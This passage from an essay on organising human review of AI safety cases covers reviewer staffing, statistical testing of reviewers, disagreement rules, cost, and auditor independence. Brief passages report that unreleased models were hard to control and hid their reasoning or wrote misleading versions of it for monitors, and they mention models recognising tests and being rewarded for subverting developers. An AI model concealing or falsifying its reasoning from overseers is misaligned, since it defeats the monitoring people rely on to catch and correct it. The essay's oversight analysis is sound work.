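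OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from the same month by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law covering risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators.

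### Staff who doubt the decision

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. According to the sources, the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

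An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Anonymous interviews show that there is serious dissent, though not what share of employees hold these views, and the people who approve a model ought to hear it before they decide. Anthropic gives the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and passes internal feedback to the board and the Trust, but only after the executives have approved the report. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, but that doesn't cover an employee who thinks everyone followed the rules and still reached the wrong conclusion.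 A company could fix this with little effort by attaching dissenting opinions, signed or anonymous, to the report before anyone approves it.

### Staffing a review

Research on reviewers supports some ways of organising a review more strongly than others. The ratings below are judgements about how well each one would carry over to AI safety cases.

| Staffing choice | Strength of evidence | Main reason for the rating |
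|---|---|---|
| Match specialists to parts of the argument | Moderate | Extra statisticians improved papers in a trial, but extra librarians had no clear effect on them |
| Have reviewers read alone before they confer | Moderate | A second reader finds many new flaws, but nobody has tested the order of reading and discussion on safety cases |
| Have one person check only the reasoning | Weak | It targets something readers neglect, but is untested on safety cases |
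| Use outsiders who can see the evidence | Strong for access, moderate for independence | Some false premises are undetectable without records, while the best trial of independence comes from pollution audits |
| Agree in advance how to settle disagreements | Weak | The support is mostly arithmetic and experience |

For the invented case of the 40 practice intrusions, a company would need someone who tests computer security, someone who runs electricity networks, and someone who knows how training makes a model refuse requests. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, and expects other teams to need a similar mix. Anthropic's policy already allows different outside reviewers to take different sections. But flaws can lie between sections, such as the omission of handovers from the European airspace case,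 so at least two people should read the whole document.

Each reviewer should start work alone, before opening the developer's analysis. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers first work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, then compare their list with the developer's. Anthropic's August report considers eight routes by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that arguing against eight routes Anthropic chose gives little assurance about any it didn't think of. A reviewer who begins with those eight will probably spend most of the time checking them. Each reviewer should also submit a dated list of doubts before the first meeting. The lists preserve minority doubts, and their overlap can be used to estimate roughly how many flaws everyone missed.

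The reasoning reviewer assumes that every factual premise is true and asks whether the conclusion follows as strongly as claimed, while the specialists check the premises. In the intrusion case, a specialist would open the logs and find the refusals. The reasoning reviewer would ask what 40 failures could prove about a determined user even if every one was genuine, and write down the strongest conclusion the evidence supports. This reviewer needs good statistical training but doesn't have to know anything about electricity networks.

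Outside reviewers get more from their access if the developer's claims are specific. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify particular safety claims. Apollo will examine four such claims in its four-month pilot at OpenAI, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Reviewers can work out which records to request from claims this specific, but not from a general claim that the model is safe.

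### When reviewers disagree

Averaging reviewers' ratings can bury a decisive objection, and giving everyone a veto blocks many sound arguments. A workable rule would treat specific objections and general unease differently:

1. Each reviewer lists specific objections and separately rates how doubtful the argument seems overall.
2. The developer answers every objection in writing, and the reviewer who raised it states whether the answer removes it.
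3. If it doesn't, a specialist who has not taken part decides by a fixed date whether the objection is supported and would change the conclusion.
4. An objection that survives blocks the release until the developer supplies new evidence, narrows the claim or limits the use of the system.
5. The panel averages only the remaining general doubts, and rejects the argument if the average passes a threshold set beforehand.

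An executive who wants to override the fourth step should have to give written reasons and get the board's approval first. The rule is untested and could still fail if the specialist in the third step is wrong. Its advantage is that it stops people from relying on a vague suspicion or a majority vote to settle a question they could answer by checking a file.

Reviewers should also agree beforehand on how much evidence each claim needs, because some disagreements, like those among mathematicians about proofs, come from different standards. Reviewers applying company safety policies could easily disagree for this reason. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms that the policies' thresholds are too loosely defined for outsiders to verify. It quotes British government guidance that thresholds should be specific enough for observers with the same information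 to agree on whether a model has crossed them.

### Choosing and training the reviewers

Job titles and academic rank barely predicted who would review well for medical journals, so a company should choose reviewers by how they perform on test cases. Everyone who judges test results should have practical training in statistics, which is supported by fairly good evidence. They should then practise on short safety arguments of many kinds, some flawed and some sound, and find out after each one whether they were right. This resembles the teaching that worked best in critical-thinking classes, but no trial has shown that it helps with long technical documents.

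Executives and directors could take a shorter version of the training. A director who has accepted the page about 40 failed intrusions and then seen the appendix may be more willing to ask what the reviewers could not check.

### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

A test needs flawed and sound cases that look alike, and the safest way to produce them is in matched pairs. In the sound version of the intrusion case, the developer retrains the model to attempt every task, it still fails, and the developer concludes that it probably can't carry out a real intrusion. In the flawed version, an appendix records 31 refusals, but the developer concludes that the model "cannot" carry out a real intrusion. Independent specialists should check the sound versions for accidental flaws before the test. Each reviewer sees only one version, doesn't know how many cases are flawed, and gets credit for a rejection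 only by naming the real flaw. Reviewers should be able to find some flaws only by requesting records from an examiner, who plays the developer and supplies whatever they ask for.

It takes many flawed cases to show that a reviewer is very reliable. A reviewer who catches exactly 95% of flawed cases has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching n of them in a row, which first falls below 5% when n is 59. A less reliable reviewer would have an even smaller chance. A perfect score on 59 flawed cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that a reviewer catches at least 95% of such cases.

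| Share of flawed cases the reviewer must catch | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The regulator in the first worked example needed reviewers who catch 97% of flawed arguments, which takes 99 cases without a miss.

Such a test also fails many excellent reviewers. Someone who catches 99% of flawed cases has only a 55% chance of getting all 59 right. Allowing one miss raises that chance to 76% but lengthens the test to 93 cases.

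The test also needs a pass mark for the sound cases. If a reviewer rejects no more than six of 59 sound cases, we can be 95% confident that their false-alarm rate is below 20%. The whole test would then contain 118 cases and, at two hours each, take about six working weeks.

### What to do with only a few realistic cases

Two hours is enough time to review a page or two of argument, but not a full safety case. The review of DeepMind's case took four person-months, and at that rate one person would need almost 20 years to review 59 flawed cases. Also, few AI companies have published a full safety case.

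If all 59 flawed cases are versions of the same document, each counting refusals as failures in a slightly different setting, a perfect score shows only that the reviewer recognises that mistake. The guarantee covers only the kinds of case in the test, and a new AI system may bring a kind that nobody thought to include.

A perfect score on ten realistic cases shows, with 95% confidence, only that a reviewer catches at least 74% of such cases. A reviewer who misses four of the ten almost certainly catches less than 85%. A company can therefore screen out weak reviewers with far fewer cases than it needs to certify strong ones.

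Companies and regulators could build a shared, secret bank of test cases based on flaws uncovered in past reviews, such as the miscounted survey answers that METR found. Each case would become less useful as more people learned of it. Reviewers could also build a record gradually, but at two flawed cases a month, 59 would take two and a half years, and by then the earliest results would concern outdated systems. A panel could take the test together, which would measure the group judgement that the organisation relies on, but the panel would need retesting whenever its members changed.

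For now, nobody can honestly certify that a person catches 95% of the flaws in full-length AI safety cases. A certificate should state how many cases the holder judged, what kinds they were, and how many sound cases the holder rejected.

### Can a thorough review keep up with releases?

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described its models as of 15 July. A team that started reviewing it in mid-August and took three months, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did, would have finished in mid-November. By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its *Announcements* lists under 9 November. Anthropic also put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a reviewer may start under one version and finish under another.

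Much of the delay comes from part-time work and a late start. Four full-time reviewers could do as much work within Anthropic's 30-day limit as the DeepMind team did, but they would still have to wait for the developer to answer questions or run new tests.

Outsiders have traditionally tested only the finished version of a model, but embedded evaluators can start much earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they have to, because a model can do damage inside the company before its release. OpenAI accepts in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards.

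Reviewers don't need to repeat the whole review for each model. A developer could maintain one safety argument across models, mark what has changed, and state in advance which observations would make the argument invalid. Reviewers would then concentrate on the changes and on whether the old evidence still applies. They can also stop early if they find serious gaps. The DeepMind team noticed such gaps almost immediately, and reports that with closer contact it could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information. Two experienced readers might do this first check in a couple of days, and only arguments that pass it would get the longer review.

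Some arguments will still take months to review. If the review isn't finished when the product is ready, the company has to choose between delaying the release, restricting it, and taking the risk of a full release. It should make that choice openly rather than shorten the review to fit the launch date.

### Cost and the shortage of experts

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest companies. If a reviewer costs $500,000 a year, a full-time panel of six costs $3 million. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Smaller developers have more reason to object to the cost, and a regulator could reasonably demand less of them when their systems are less dangerous.

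Qualified reviewers are harder to find than funding. A reviewer for Anthropic must understand how AI tests can mislead, and must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. These independence rules exclude many of the people who know the technology best. But some members of the DeepMind team were working on safety cases for the first time, so newcomers with strong backgrounds in related fields can contribute if experienced reviewers work alongside them.

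If companies share the few existing experts, they risk sharing those experts' blind spots too. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the whole industry relied on METR, a mistake in its methods could affect every company's decisions at once, however good its staff are.

### Can the developer capture its reviewers?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the study's design and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It let each company redact non-public details and withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It stands by those conclusions,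 and the companies had no right to approve the final report. But readers can't know how different the report would have been if METR had not needed the companies' cooperation for the next report.

Payment creates a similar problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

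In a randomised trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed how pollution auditors were chosen, paid and checked in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each industrial plant chose and paid its own auditor. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, and a pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI system. Still, the results are a good reason for someone other than the developer to choose the reviewers and set their pay.

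Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by requiring the Trust to approve its outside reviewers. Contracts can help too. Apollo's contract with OpenAI lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. No such contract should allow a silent withdrawal, because a company is most likely to want one when the findings are bad.

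### Relying less on argument

If people are unreliable at judging safety arguments, companies could rely more on direct tests and on limits that make a wrong judgement less harmful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of such protection, including isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse after release.

Tests can't completely replace argument, because someone has to explain why a test result predicts behaviour outside the test. The 40 practice intrusions were a direct test, and the flaw was in how the company interpreted them. Interpreting test results is even harder when models recognise tests or hide their reasoning from monitors.

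Limits on use are more promising, partly because the argument for them can be much shorter. A reviewer can check whether a model has internet access far more easily than whether it would misuse that access. Limits can also reduce risk more than better reviewing can. Suppose 8% of accepted arguments are flawed, and one in 100 systems accepted on flawed arguments causes a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe from flawed arguments is then 0.08% for each accepted system. Reviewers good enough to halve the share of flawed arguments would cut that risk to 0.04%. With the same reviewers, limits that cut the chance of catastrophe after a mistaken acceptance to one in 1,000 would cut it to 0.008%.

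Limits withhold useful systems from some people and take computing power to enforce. They also need inspection, as the lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters showed. According to The Next Web, the August report that disclosed the lapse also downgraded the company's February verdict. A board that approves a system on condition that a filter stays on should therefore ask who will keep checking the filter, and what happens to the approval if the filter is off.
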